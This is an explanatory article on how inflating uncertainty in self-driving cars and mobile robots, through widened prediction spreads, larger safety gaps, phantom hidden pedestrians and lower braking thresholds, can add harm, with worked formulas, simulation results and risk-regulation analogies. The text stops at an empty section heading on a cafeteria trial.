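# When extra caution makes an AI system less safe: inflated uncertainty, frozen robots and unnecessary braking

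## What does it mean to inflate an AI system's uncertainty?

An AI system that moves, such as a self-driving car or a delivery robot, has to act on estimates of what is around it and what will happen next. Engineers often make such a system plan for more uncertainty, or more hazards, than its best estimate contains. This practice is uncertainty inflation. It is meant to prevent accidents, and often does, but the extra caution can also cause harm.

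A self-driving car is travelling down a street of parked vans at dusk when its camera detects a dark upright shape forty metres ahead, at the kerb beside one of the vans. The shape could be a person about to cross or a rubbish bin, and the car's software estimates a 60 percent chance that it is a person. The car can carry on, ease off or brake.

*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual software of a self-driving car as four parts that run in sequence. Perception turns sensor readings into a list of objects. Prediction estimates where each object may be over the next few seconds. The planner uses those predictions to choose a path and a speed, and control carries out the choice by steering and braking. Errors in one part can affect the parts after it, as the survey *Trajectory Prediction for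 Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes for detection and tracking. Suppose perception had put the chance that the object was a person at 40 percent and had passed on only the most likely label. Prediction would have received "bin", and the planner would have treated the object as one that never moves.

The system's nominal model is its best estimate of how the world behaves, before anyone adds a safety margin. For the street scene, the model might be that bins stay put, that people walk at a little over a metre per second, and that someone standing at a kerb steps out within three seconds one time in fifty. Theorists often write such a model as a Markov decision process (MDP), which lists the possible states, the available actions, a reward for each step, and the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each next state. Because the estimate can be wrong, *Online Robust Planning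 under Model Uncertainty* (2025) distinguishes the true probabilities from the estimated ones, and the planner has access only to the estimates.

### Chance, and doubt about the model

Even a perfect model of pedestrians could give only the probability that this one will step out in the next three seconds. This is aleatoric uncertainty, or uncertainty about a chance event. The estimate of one in fifty may also be wrong, perhaps because the training data included few people standing beside vans at dusk. This is epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty about the model. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) gives the example of a construction site with a layout unlike anything in the training data, and notes that more data from rare situations can in principle reduce epistemic uncertainty.

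A toy problem in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows the difference between uncertainty that experience can reduce and uncertainty that it can't. A decision-maker repeatedly picks one of two actions. The first leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise. The second swaps the two probabilities. After either one, the process returns to the start. If p is known to be one half, experience doesn't help, and each trip has a 50% chance of ending badly whichever action the decision-maker picks. If p is either 0 or 1 and the decision-maker doesn't know which, the first trip is still a coin toss, but its result reveals p, so every later trip can end well.

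The boundary between chance and doubt about the model is less clear on a real road. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* classifies sensor noise and limited sensing range as chance, yet a better camera would reduce both. Engineers also tend to express doubt about the model by increasing the numbers that represent chance. The planner then receives one larger number, from which it can't determine that a second look at the shape would resolve the doubt.

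### Five ways to add caution

One way to inflate a system's uncertainty is to widen the spread of its predictions. Prediction software usually gives a most likely future position and a covariance, a set of numbers that describes how wide the spread around that position is in each direction. The covariance can be drawn on the road as an ellipse. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows how a standard tracking method adds uncertainty at every step that brings no new measurement, so the ellipse grows with time even when nobody inflates it. In Shah and colleagues' planner, the car must stay outside an ellipse that contains the other vehicle's centre with a chosen probability, with extra room for the size of both vehicles. Multiplying the covariance by four doubles the ellipse's length and width. The car then swings wider or slows down, and it may have no permitted path if the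 ellipse fills the road.

In a driving simulator, Shah and colleagues multiplied the spread of their predictions by factors from a quarter to five. With the better of their two prediction systems, the car made 60 percent of an expert driver's progress at the original spread, 70 percent at a quarter of it and 58 percent at five times. The overall driving score was 0.77 at a third of the original spread, 0.73 at the original and 0.64 at five times. The difference between the first two scores is within the noise, but the drop to 0.64 is harder to dismiss as noise. Shah and colleagues conclude that the original predictions were already too cautious. A nominal model is only a best estimate, and it can contain unintended caution before anyone inflates its uncertainty.

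Other planners compute a collision probability for each path and reject any path above a limit. Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, simulated a small robot using such a planner in a corridor full of pedestrians. They compared uncertainty spreads that were too narrow with spreads that were too wide. In the densest crowd, a wide spread around the pedestrians alone cut the robot's average speed from 0.80 to 0.72 metres per second and raised the share of successful runs from 88 to 95 percent. However, widening several spreads at once can lower the computed collision probability instead of raising it.

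Engineers can also leave the predictions alone and enlarge the safety distance. A common starting point is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules with explicit formulas for safe gaps. *VLM-CASE* (2026) uses this version for a car following another:

minimum gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v_L²/(2b_L) + Δ

Here v is the car's speed and v_L is the speed of the car in front, ρ is the response time, a is the most the car might accelerate during that time, and b and b_L are the braking rates of the two cars. The last term, Δ, is a margin for poor visibility. It grows with speed and is zero when the view ahead is perfect.

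Cautious assumptions add up. Suppose, for illustration, that both cars travel at 15 metres per second, with a response time of one second and no acceleration. If both can brake at 6 metres per second squared, the gap without the visibility margin Δ is 15 metres. If the rule instead assumes that the car in front brakes at 8 and the car behind at only 5, the gap grows to about 23 metres, again before adding Δ. *ScenePilot* (2026) attributes the conservatism of RSS distances to such assumptions about reaction time and braking. The planner responds by dropping back or passing the van with more clearance. The margin can also vary, as in *Residual-Aware Distributionally Robust EKF* (2026), where the zone around an obstacle grows and shrinks with the robot's current uncertainty about its own position.

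Another method is to add hypothetical hazards, which are obstacles that nobody has seen. In the street scene, the engineer would have the car plan for a child behind the van even if the camera showed nothing there. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses the term "phantom vehicles" for hidden cars that a planner must allow for. The car's response depends heavily on where in the software the engineer adds the phantom.

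Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, tested this with a simulated car approaching the crest of a hill at about 15 metres per second. Near the top, it can see only 15 metres ahead. With the simulation's braking limit and delay, it needs roughly 25 metres to stop from that speed, so it would have to slow to about 11 metres per second to be sure of stopping for a stationary car just out of sight. They ran three versions of the planner, each with the road clear and with a stopped car over the crest. The first made no allowance for hidden cars, kept its speed and could not stop in time. The second had a separate safety filter that checked the finished plan against possible hidden cars. It did nothing for two seconds and then braked as hard as it could, whether or not a car was there. On the clear road, it then sped up until the filter intervened again.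 The third accounted for the same possible hidden cars while choosing its plan, so it slowed early and smoothly and could still stop in time.

A planner can also replace the single nominal model with a set of models, called the ambiguity set, and choose the plan that does best under the worst of them. A number called the radius controls how far models in the set may differ from the nominal model, and a radius of zero means the planner trusts the nominal model fully. Suppose the nominal model gives a 2 percent chance that the person steps out, and the radius lets five percentage points of probability move from one outcome to another. The planner then acts as though the chance were 7 percent, and it gives up some speed for a plan that works better if the chance is that high. In the experiments of *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026), an outcome with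 zero probability in the nominal model keeps zero probability in every model in the set. Planning for the worst model in such a set therefore differs from adding a phantom, because it will not consider a child behind the van if the nominal model gives that possibility zero probability.

The simplest change is to lower the threshold for braking or asking for help, so that the system acts on weaker evidence while its predictions stay the same. A car that brakes when the chance of a person passes 50 percent would brake for many more bins if the threshold were 20 percent. This counts as a kind of inflation because it has the same effect as multiplying the odds of a person by four and keeping the old threshold. Asking for help can mean calling a remote operator or, in testing, switching from automated to human control, which is called a disengagement. Nyberg and colleagues cite Apple's 2023 report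 to California's motor vehicle department, which described 11 cases in which something blocked a test car's sensors and the safety driver had to take over.

### Whose harm, and which kind of success

Whether any of this makes the world safer depends on which harms are counted. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) reports that technical standards define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and harm as injury to people or damage to property or the environment. The United Nations and European Union rules it reviews cover other road users as well as the people in the vehicle. Total harm is similarly broad. It is the expected harm to everyone affected, including people who have nothing to do with the system, with each possible injury or loss weighted by its probability.

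Precaution harm is the harm that a protective action itself causes. If a car brakes hard for a rubbish bin and the van behind hits the car, the injuries in the van are precaution harm. A precaution is worth taking when the harm it would prevent, weighted by the probability that the danger is real, exceeds the harm it causes.

Safety engineering has not always accounted for this second quantity. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reviews the definitions in the main automotive standards. In one of them, ISO 26262, a hazard has to come from a malfunction, meaning a failure or a departure from what the designers intended. A robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane because its designers programmed it to stop when uncertain has not malfunctioned, even if it blocks a fire engine. A later standard, ISO 21448, adds gaps in the specification and technical limits of the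 system, but Koopman and Widen find that it still emphasizes crashes.

They also object to relying on a single sum. They imagine a technology that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths, and expect that many people would reject it. They would rather treat safety as a list of constraints, with limits on who may bear the risk. That is a good reason to state who suffers the harm alongside any total. The total is still necessary, because without it nobody can tell whether a precaution has reduced harm or only moved it.

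Arguments about cautious machines often fail to distinguish between the safety of the system itself, the safety of everyone, and progress towards the goal. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) gives separate mathematical proofs for related properties. A robot has passive safety if it never collides while it is moving, but it may still stop directly in front of something that cannot stop in time. Passive friendly safety also requires the robot to leave others enough room to avoid hitting it, and proving this requires assumptions about how fast they react and how hard they can brake. Neither property requires the robot to make progress, so the paper proves separately that it can reach a goal.

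Passive safety roughly matches the first yardstick. Passive friendly safety covers only part of the second, since it concerns collisions with the robot and not, for example, a crash between two other cars that swerve around it. A robot that stalls in an empty corridor fails only the third yardstick, while one that stalls in a motorway lane fails the second and third but not the first. Trautman describes the freezing robot problem, in which a planner finds every path unsafe and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres, but the term "freezing" could describe either kind of stall.

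Delay is harder to classify. Nolte and colleagues point out that overly cautious driving reduces mobility, and their broader notion of harm can include that loss. But delay is different from injury, and counting every lost minute as harm would merge the third yardstick into the second. Delay belongs in total harm when it leads to injury or damage, as it can when an ambulance is stuck in the queue.

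Inflated uncertainty can increase total harm in four ways. First, the system may stop or stall where standing still is dangerous. Second, it may brake hard or swerve for a danger that does not exist. Third, it may avoid a collision but shift the harm to other people, such as a driver behind it or a patient waiting for help. Fourth, engineers or users may grow tired of false alarms and turn the safeguard down or switch it off.

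## When does guarding against a danger that may not exist reduce harm?

For a car that has to decide whether to brake, weighing the harm prevented against the harm caused takes five numbers. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, and L the loss if the car does nothing about a real one. Braking averts a share e of that loss, usually less than all of it, because the car may still hit the person at a lower speed. With probability q, braking also causes precaution harm R, for example when the van behind runs into the car. On average, braking saves p·e·L and costs q·R, so it reduces total harm when

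p·e·L > q·R, or equivalently p > q·R / (e·L)

In an invented example, hitting the hazard causes 100 units of harm and a rear-end crash causes 5. Braking prevents 90 percent of the harm from the hazard but leads to a rear-end crash one time in ten, a rate far too high for real traffic but chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Each braking then causes 0.5 units of harm on average and prevents 90 if the hazard is real, so the break-even probability of a hazard is 0.5/90, or about 0.56 percent. This rule is very cautious even without inflated uncertainty, because a car that brakes at exactly that probability brakes for nothing about 179 times out of 180.

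Now an engineer multiplies every estimated hazard probability by ten, so the car brakes whenever its original estimate is above 0.056 percent. If the true risk is 0.1 percent, braking averts 0.09 units of harm and causes 0.5. The inflation changes the car's behaviour only when the original estimate is between 0.056 and 0.56 percent, because the car drives on below that range and brakes above it either way. When the estimates are right, braking in that range does more harm than good on average, so inflating them can't reduce total harm in this model.

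The result reverses if the estimates are too low. Suppose the true risk is 1 percent and the car's software puts it at 0.1 percent. Without inflation the car drives on, although braking would have averted 0.9 units of harm and caused 0.5. Multiplying the estimate by ten restores the true figure, and the car brakes. In practice, an estimate of 0.1 percent will be right in some situations and ten times too low in others, and the engineer can't tell which are which. Braking in all of them reduces harm overall only if their average true risk is above 0.56 percent, which here means that slightly more than half of the estimates have to be too low. Whether inflation helps therefore depends on the errors a particular estimator actually makes.

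If the engineer also multiplies the harm from rear-end crashes by ten, the tens on both sides of the inequality cancel and the car brakes at 0.56 percent again. Inflation changes behaviour only when it enlarges some dangers and not others. Leaving out a danger has the same effect as inflating the others. If the designers count only injuries inside their own car and R therefore falls from 5 to 1, the car brakes at 0.11 percent, as it would if they had multiplied every hazard probability by five.

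### Uneven margins

Regulators faced this problem decades before self-driving cars. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) examined how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated the cancer risk from chemicals. The agency looked for a "plausible upper bound" instead of a best estimate, and its analysts picked a cautious value at each step. They often assumed that factories ran at full capacity, and they used results from the most sensitive strain of laboratory animal. To estimate the highest individual risk, they assumed that someone spent their whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot.

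Each of these choices can look sensible by itself, but the margins multiply. If a risk is the product of five factors and the analysts double each one, the estimate is 32 times too high. Nichols and Zeckhauser describe an analysis of a dry-cleaning fluid in which choosing between two values for each of only three factors changed the estimate by a factor of 35,000. The same thing can happen in a car if the perception, prediction and planning teams each add a margin without knowing about the others'.

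A uniform 32-fold exaggeration would at least preserve the order of the risks, but margins are rarely uniform because the least understood dangers tend to get the largest ones. In an example from Nichols and Zeckhauser, substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but analysts overestimate A by a factor of two and B by a factor of ten. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A. If the two are substitutes, a regulator who bans B pushes its users to A and causes more cancers. On the road, an automated car might add a large margin to the risk that a child is behind a parked van, and none to the risk from a driver following close behind.

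We know less about how often such mix-ups have led to deaths. Nichols and Zeckhauser call the effect of cautious assessments on total risk "an open question", and the real case they discuss in most detail ended well. When the EPA proposed to cut the lead in petrol, critics warned that benzene, which causes cancer, would increase. The benzene estimate was extrapolated from workers who had breathed more than a thousand times the usual concentration, while the lead estimate counted only effects that researchers had seen at or near everyday levels. Even with the more cautious method applied to benzene, the estimate for petrol stations was fewer than four cancer cases a year. The EPA thought cutting lead might prevent 5,000 deaths a year, and it went ahead.

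The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a broader objection in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2002). The strong form of that principle calls for regulation of any activity that might be harmful and requires the activity's supporters to prove that it is safe. Sunstein argues that the principle gives no guidance, because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. Taken literally, it forbids "inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between". If there might be a child ahead and there is a van behind, a car with a rule against any action that might injure someone could neither drive on nor brake.

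Sunstein argues that people find the precautionary principle useful only because they overlook some of the risks. A planner that checks for collisions ahead but has no term for the traffic behind overlooks risks in the same way. Sunstein still accepts that it can make sense to spend a lot to prevent a small chance of disaster, and gives spending on protection against terrorist attacks as an example. This is compatible with the threshold rule, under which braking is justified at very low probabilities when L is large enough.

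### The case for a margin anyway

Defenders of extra caution are right that killing a child is far worse than denting a bumper, which is a reason to raise L rather than p. Raising L from 100 to 1,000 lowers the threshold to 0.056 percent, which has the same effect as inflating p tenfold, so an engineer who does both for the same reason counts the child's death twice. Raising L is also more selective, since it makes the car more careful around possible pedestrians without making it brake for possible plastic bags. Nichols and Zeckhauser reason the same way about cancer. If people dread it more than other causes of death, regulators should give each cancer death more weight without changing the estimated number of deaths.

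They also answer an argument from risk aversion. People reasonably pay $200 to insure a $100,000 house against a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing it, although the expected loss is only $100. But suppose someone has to choose between two chemicals. The first causes cancer in 1 in 10,000 people for each year of exposure. The second is probably harmless, but there is a 5 percent chance that it causes cancer in 1 in 1,000. Many people would avoid the second because its worst case is ten times worse, yet its overall risk is 1 in 20,000, half that of the first. Since the person exposed either gets cancer or doesn't, only the overall probability matters to them, and choosing the first chemical as the "safe" one doubles their risk.

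A better argument for caution is that a death is permanent, while a driver can make up for a few seconds of slow driving. Slowing down also gives the car time to check again, a benefit the formula above omits because it treats braking as a single, final decision. A car that slows for a dark shape at the kerb may identify it as a rubbish bin a second later and speed up again.

This supports gentle precautions much more than violent ones, because an injury in the van behind can be permanent too. To extend the invented example, suppose easing off averts only half the loss but causes a rear-end crash 2 percent of the time. Easing off reduces expected harm when the risk is above 0.2 percent, and hard braking becomes the better choice only above 1 percent. A planner that can only brake hard or carry on has no good option for risks between those two levels.

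The remaining argument is that the estimates themselves are too low. Adam Finkel, then at the research institute Resources for the Future, made it in 1989 in reply to critics of cautious cancer estimates. He pointed out that the EPA's assessments commonly ignored chemicals that people inhale from hot shower water, and that they treated people as if they were as alike as inbred laboratory rats. Models of how pollution spreads often predicted lower concentrations than researchers measured. One group found that the cautious method agreed fairly well, on average, with human cancer figures for about two dozen substances that had reasonable data on both animals and people. If that holds more widely, much of the apparent exaggeration was offsetting errors that made the estimates too low.

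Finkel also objected that many uncertain quantities have a long upper tail. In a sample of 5,000 homes in Pennsylvania, the average level of radon, a radioactive gas, was about 10 picocuries per litre, and only about one home in five exceeded it. An analyst who used the level in a typical home would have understated the average exposure.

Finkel and his opponents disagree less than they seem to, because both warn against considering only the most likely value of a risk. Nichols and Zeckhauser want regulators to use the mean, which also takes into account less likely but much higher values. If a risk has a 90 percent chance of being 1 in 100,000 and a 10 percent chance of being 1 in 10,000, the mean is 1.9 in 100,000, almost twice the most likely value. Perception software makes the same error when it passes on only the most likely label for an object.

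They still disagree about whether the standard procedures produce estimates above the mean, and Finkel adds that best estimates can also rank risks wrongly. He wants analysts to report the whole range of possible values so that officials can openly choose how cautious to be in each case. Engineers now have formal methods for making that choice, but they first need to know which dangers their software underestimates.

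### Road users hidden from view

A planner that reacts only to detected objects treats the probability of a child behind a parked van as zero, which is clearly too low. Nyberg and colleagues list three collisions from 2023 and 2024 in which a driverless Waymo car couldn't see another road user in time. A city bus hid a car in the first, a delivery truck hid a cyclist in the second, and an SUV hid a car turning left in the third. The collisions caused only minor injuries, but they show that the danger is real.

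Many planners guard against road users they can't see by adding phantoms, which are imagined cars and pedestrians. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) describes the common approach, in which phantoms start just beyond the visible area and the software works out everywhere they could reach over the next few seconds. A phantom car usually has to follow a lane, but a phantom pedestrian can walk in any direction, so the region it might occupy grows as a circle. In *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023), the circle's radius grows at each time step by the assumed walking speed multiplied by the length of the step. The self-driving car must then be able to stop before entering any of these regions.

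Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, turn this requirement into a speed limit. They put the phantom at the hidden spot closest to the car's path, and let Δs be the distance from the car to the point where the two could meet. The car travels v·t during its reaction time t and then another v²/(2a) while it brakes at rate a. These two distances must add up to less than Δs, which gives

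v < √(t²a² + 2aΔs) − t·a

With a reaction time of one second and braking at 6.5 metres per second squared, the limit is 39 km/h at a distance of 20 metres, 14 km/h at 5 metres and 3 km/h at 1 metre. The limit applies only while the phantom could still step out before the car passes.

How much the car must slow down depends heavily on the gap between it and the parked vehicles. At the walking speed that Graubohm and colleagues assume, 1.6 metres per second, a pedestrian crosses a one-metre gap in about 0.6 seconds. This is less than the car's reaction time, so the car has to keep slowing down until its sensors can see round the front of the parked vehicle. A three-metre gap takes the pedestrian 1.9 seconds to cross. By the same formula, a car doing 40 km/h then needs no extra slowing, because at every moment it can either stop in time or pass before the pedestrian reaches its path.

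In *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), the planner sets a speed limit at a particular place on the road. This works better than just lowering the car's target speed, because with a lower target alone the car may reach the danger before it has slowed down. In simulation, the method cut the average collision rate by a factor of up to 6.14 compared with a planner that ignored hidden areas, but crossing an intersection took 1.48 times as long. *Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Yu, Vasudevan and Johnson-Roberson, 2018) used road layouts to estimate where unseen vehicles might come from. On simulated intersections from real maps, with up to five other vehicles, its method reduced collisions by a factor of 4.8 and made the ride more comfortable.

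These large benefits depend on how well the phantoms match the hidden road users in the test. In *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark*, the simulated car cut its speed by 65 percent beside two parked cars before a hidden pedestrian appeared, then stopped briefly to let the person cross. The pedestrian walked at 0.84 metres per second, the highest speed the planner allowed for, so we can't tell from this test what would have happened with a running child.

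*OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) offers a more useful comparison for judging whether phantoms are worth having. Ma and colleagues inserted hidden pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles into recorded traffic and tested three versions of a simple simulated driver. The basic version reacts only to what it can see. The second adds phantoms near parked vehicles and in crossing lanes. The third adds no phantoms and aims for 30 percent of its normal speed. They chose that figure so that the third version would cover about the same distance as the second in a set of trial scenes.

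In the 145 hardest tests, a car at ordinary speed could avoid the crash only by acting before the hazard came into view. A search through more than a thousand manoeuvres found none that worked after that point. The table gives the share of tests in which each driver hit the hidden road user, and the median distance each driver covered in four seconds with the hazard removed.

| Simulated driver | Hidden pedestrian | Hidden cyclist | Hidden vehicle |
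|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts only to what it sees | 100%, 41 m | 100%, 43 m | 100%, 63 m |
| Adds phantoms | 24%, 17 m | 33%, 21 m | 16%, 49 m |
| Drives slowly everywhere | 12%, 24 m | 21%, 24 m | 11%, 37 m |

The results in the first row are bad almost by definition, given how Ma and colleagues selected the tests. Planning around phantoms prevented between two thirds and five sixths of the collisions, a strong result for a method that guards against things nobody has seen. But driving slowly everywhere prevented more, and in the tests with pedestrians and cyclists the car also travelled farther. Phantoms had an advantage only with hidden vehicles, where the car covered 49 metres, compared with 37 when driving slowly everywhere, though it hit the hazard slightly more often. Hidden vehicles probably differ because they come out of a few known lanes, so the car needs to slow down in fewer places,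 whereas almost any parked car could hide a pedestrian.

Both cautious drivers look worse on a stricter measure. A slow car sometimes avoids a collision only because it arrives after the other road user has crossed. Ma and colleagues therefore also counted the runs in which the car reached the encounter on time and got through it without a collision or a road violation. Neither cautious driver did this in more than 36 percent of the hardest tests for any type of road user. In easier tests, where the car could still respond after seeing the hazard, there were fewer collisions for caution to prevent. The basic driver hit 6.5 percent of the hidden pedestrians, and the driver with phantoms hit 0.4 percent.

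### How often is somebody there?

Every one of those tests contained a hidden road user on a collision course, which is very rare on real streets. Ma and colleagues also replayed 33,648 unmodified recordings of real traffic, with a simulated car following the recorded route. About a fifth of the recordings had a hidden road user who could have reached the car's path. Only three recordings contained a conflict that met the criteria for a test, and in each the car had at least four seconds to respond. For an ordinary parked van, then, p is tiny, so the case for slowing down depends on L being large and the slowing itself doing little harm.

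Another of their experiments shows that slowing down can do harm. They further trained LatentDriver, a driving model trained on recorded trips, on examples of successful avoidance. In the easier tests, it hit 24 percent of the hidden road users, compared with 78 percent for a version given the same amount of extra training on ordinary driving alone. A little over half of the improvement came from driving more slowly, and the rest came from better-timed responses.

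Ma and colleagues then tried both versions in 148 natural encounters from the recordings, with no inserted hazard. Contact with the other road user rose from 3.4 percent of runs to 23.4 percent, mostly because following vehicles ran into the back of the suddenly cautious car. That figure is too high, since vehicles in a replay keep to their recorded motion and can't brake. When the followers could brake at a normal rate, contact fell to 4.1 percent if they noticed the car slowing almost at once, and to 6.1 percent if they noticed a second late. These extra contacts are the q·R side of the inequality. Manufacturers have had to recall real vehicles over needless hard braking.

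The training prevents about 55 collisions per 100 hidden hazards and adds between 0.7 and 2.7 contacts per 100 natural encounters. If hitting a hidden road user is 20 times as bad as a rear-end contact, as in the invented example, the training starts to reduce overall harm when roughly somewhere between 1 in 1,600 and 1 in 400 encounters involves a hidden hazard. If it is 200 times as bad, 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 4,000 is enough. About 1 in 11,000 recordings contained such a conflict. Recordings and encounters are different units, so this comparison can't settle whether the training reduces harm overall, but it suggests that for hazards this rare, the answer depends heavily on how many rear-end crashes a designer would accept to prevent one collision with a pedestrian.

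Better planning can ease the trade-off by reducing the harm from braking, since slowing early is much easier on the driver behind than a late, hard stop. The planner that Nyberg and colleagues tested on a hill crest slowed down early and smoothly. It looks for the plan that works best if nobody is hidden ahead, but considers only plans that leave room for a safe stop if somebody is. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* uses a similar idea at a simulated intersection, where the car computes a faster trajectory and a safer fallback together. A planner that ignored hidden areas crashed in the same simulation.

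### When phantoms bring the car to a standstill

Even early, gentle slowing has a limit, which depends on what the designers assume about a possible hidden pedestrian. Graubohm and colleagues simulated a narrow street with a speed limit of 30 km/h, where oncoming traffic forces the car to pass three parked camper vans with 32.5 centimetres to spare. The trip takes 16.8 seconds with no allowance for hidden pedestrians, but 29.1 seconds if the designers assume a walking pedestrian, a one-second reaction time and moderately good brakes. Under those assumptions, the car drops below walking pace beside each van.

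The next scenario combines a very slow reaction, a road covered in black ice and a pedestrian who runs out at a sprinter's speed. The trip now takes 76 seconds. At the tightest point, the car effectively stops for people who may not be there, because the speed limit is 0.0064 metres per second. At that speed, it would take more than two and a half minutes to move one metre.

These assumptions multiply as Nichols and Zeckhauser described. If each of the three happened on one trip in a hundred, independently of the others, all three would coincide on one trip in a million, even if someone were always behind the van. Graubohm and colleagues quote the driver-assistance company Mobileye, which found that planning for the fastest possible runner would keep a car below 1 metre per second even when it passed 5 metres from the parked cars, and called this "too defensive".

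A car can also get stuck without such extreme assumptions. *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (2018) describes a simulation in which a vehicle blocked the view of a pedestrian crossing and the car behind it slowed to about 2 metres per second. The planner planned a fixed time ahead, so at this speed its plan covered only a short stretch of road, and it found no way round the vehicle. The car crept forward until it was too close to steer past.

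Driving slowly past the camper vans doesn't make the street safe either. Graubohm and colleagues point out that a child could jump out of a parked vehicle, or run into the side of a car that has already stopped. In winter, a car may brake at less than a sixth of the rate in their moderate example. They conclude that developers shouldn't decide alone which of these people a car has to be ready for. The public could accept that some of these collisions will remain unavoidable, or cities could redesign streets so that nobody can step from a hidden spot directly into the traffic lane.

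## Why do robots freeze in crowds, and are they safe when they do?

A delivery robot crossing a busy canteen can see most of the people around it, so it has less need to plan for hidden people than a car passing parked vans. But people move, and the robot's forecast of where each person will be gets less certain the further ahead it predicts. If it forecasts each person's movement separately and avoids every spot where somebody might be, it can run out of permitted paths within a couple of seconds.

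The simplest forecast assumes that a pedestrian keeps walking at the same velocity. Suppose the robot's measurement of the person's position has a standard error of σ₀ in each direction, and its measurement of their velocity has an independent error of σᵥ. After t seconds, the velocity error alone adds a position error of σᵥt. People also speed up, slow down and turn, and the effect of these random changes builds up even faster. If q stands for their strength, the variance of the predicted position in each direction is

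σ²(t) = σ₀² + σᵥ²t² + qt³/3

This formula follows from the constant-velocity Kalman filter, the tracking method that Trautman starts from. The table shows the circle that contains the person with 95 percent probability, using illustrative values of 10 centimetres for σ₀, 0.2 metres per second for σᵥ and 0.1 for q.

| Seconds ahead | Standard deviation | Radius of the circle | Area of the circle |
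|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 m | 0.4 m | 0.5 m² |
| 1 | 0.29 m | 0.7 m | 1.6 m² |
| 2 | 0.66 m | 1.6 m | 8.2 m² |
| 3 | 1.13 m | 2.8 m | 24 m² |

If five such people are in a space of 20 square metres, the combined area of their circles equals that of the space after 1.5 seconds. Some floor is still free, because the circles overlap and extend past the walls, but by three seconds a single circle is bigger than the whole space. A robot moving at 0.3 metres per second travels only 90 centimetres in those three seconds. If an engineer multiplies the covariance by four as a precaution, the combined area reaches 20 square metres after 0.8 seconds instead of 1.5.

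New measurements shrink the circles again, but a planner that requires a clear path several seconds ahead faces the same problem each time it replans. One remedy, which Trautman credits to the roboticists Du Toit and Burdick, is to keep the predicted spread equal to the measurement error, on the grounds that the robot will have new measurements by the time it gets there. Other researchers have tried to predict each person's movement more accurately, and conformal prediction can set the safety margins based on past prediction errors.

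### Why better forecasts aren't enough

Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause argued in 2010 that such remedies can't stop a robot from freezing in a dense crowd. A row of people walking shoulder to shoulder towards the robot might leave gaps too narrow for it to fit through. Even if the robot knows exactly where each of them is heading, it finds no path through the row, so it has to stop or go all the way round. A person in the robot's place would keep walking, and the others would make room.

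Trautman's thesis puts this argument in mathematical form. The planner scores each possible path by adding its length to penalties for collisions, then picks the path with the lowest expected score. Even with perfect forecasts, the robot has to fit between everyone's future paths. Each extra person leaves it less room, so the best path's score rises as the crowd grows. Uncertainty raises the score further, because it spreads each person's predicted position over a larger area. Better forecasts therefore can't help when even perfect ones leave no acceptable path.

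However, the "perfect" forecasts in this argument describe where people will go whatever the robot does, whereas real pedestrians respond to it by making room. Trautman points to recorded pedestrians who were walking side by side and moved apart when someone approached from the other direction.

Trautman's argument shows that a robot will freeze at some crowd density however good its forecasts are. Inflated uncertainty lowers that density, so the robot freezes in crowds it could otherwise have crossed. Trautman's further claim that predictive uncertainty has "little to do with" freezing is therefore too strong for ordinary crowds. The thesis itself includes a sparse crowd that the robot can cross once the uncertainty in its forecasts is kept small.

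### Forecasting the robot and the people together

There are two ways to add people's reactions to the model. The cruder one is to assume that everybody will get out of the robot's way. Trautman rejects this because it would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. The other is to treat the robot as one more member of the crowd and forecast everyone's paths jointly, with each person and the robot giving way a little.

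Trautman's version of this is called interacting Gaussian processes (IGP). A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves, here the paths that someone might take across a room. IGP starts with a separate distribution for the robot and for each person, based on what the robot has observed so far. It then multiplies them together with an interaction term ψ that makes near-collisions improbable:

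p(f_R, f₁, …, fₙ | z) = (1/Z) · ψ(f_R, f₁, …, fₙ) · p(f_R | z_R) · p(f₁ | z₁) ⋯ p(fₙ | zₙ)

Here f_R is the robot's path, f₁ to fₙ are the paths of the n people, z stands for the observations, and Z rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. The term ψ is itself a product, with one factor for each pair and each moment:

1 − α·exp(−d²/(2h²))

Here d is the distance between the two members of the pair, h sets the width of the safety margin, and α, which ranges from 0 to 1, sets its strength. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if the two are in the same place, 0.40 at a distance of h and 0.87 at twice that distance. A set of paths in which two people collide therefore becomes very improbable, while one in which both step slightly aside keeps most of its probability.

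The software then plans by predicting the most probable combination of paths. It moves the robot one step along its own path and repeats the process about ten times a second. If somebody keeps walking straight at the robot, the new observations outweigh the initial assumption that the person will step aside, and the robot goes round them.

A second version, multiple-goal IGP, also allows for several places a person might be heading, such as the pizza counter or the drinks machine in a canteen. The software learns these destinations beforehand from where people tend to linger and how they move between those spots.

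### The cafeteria trial

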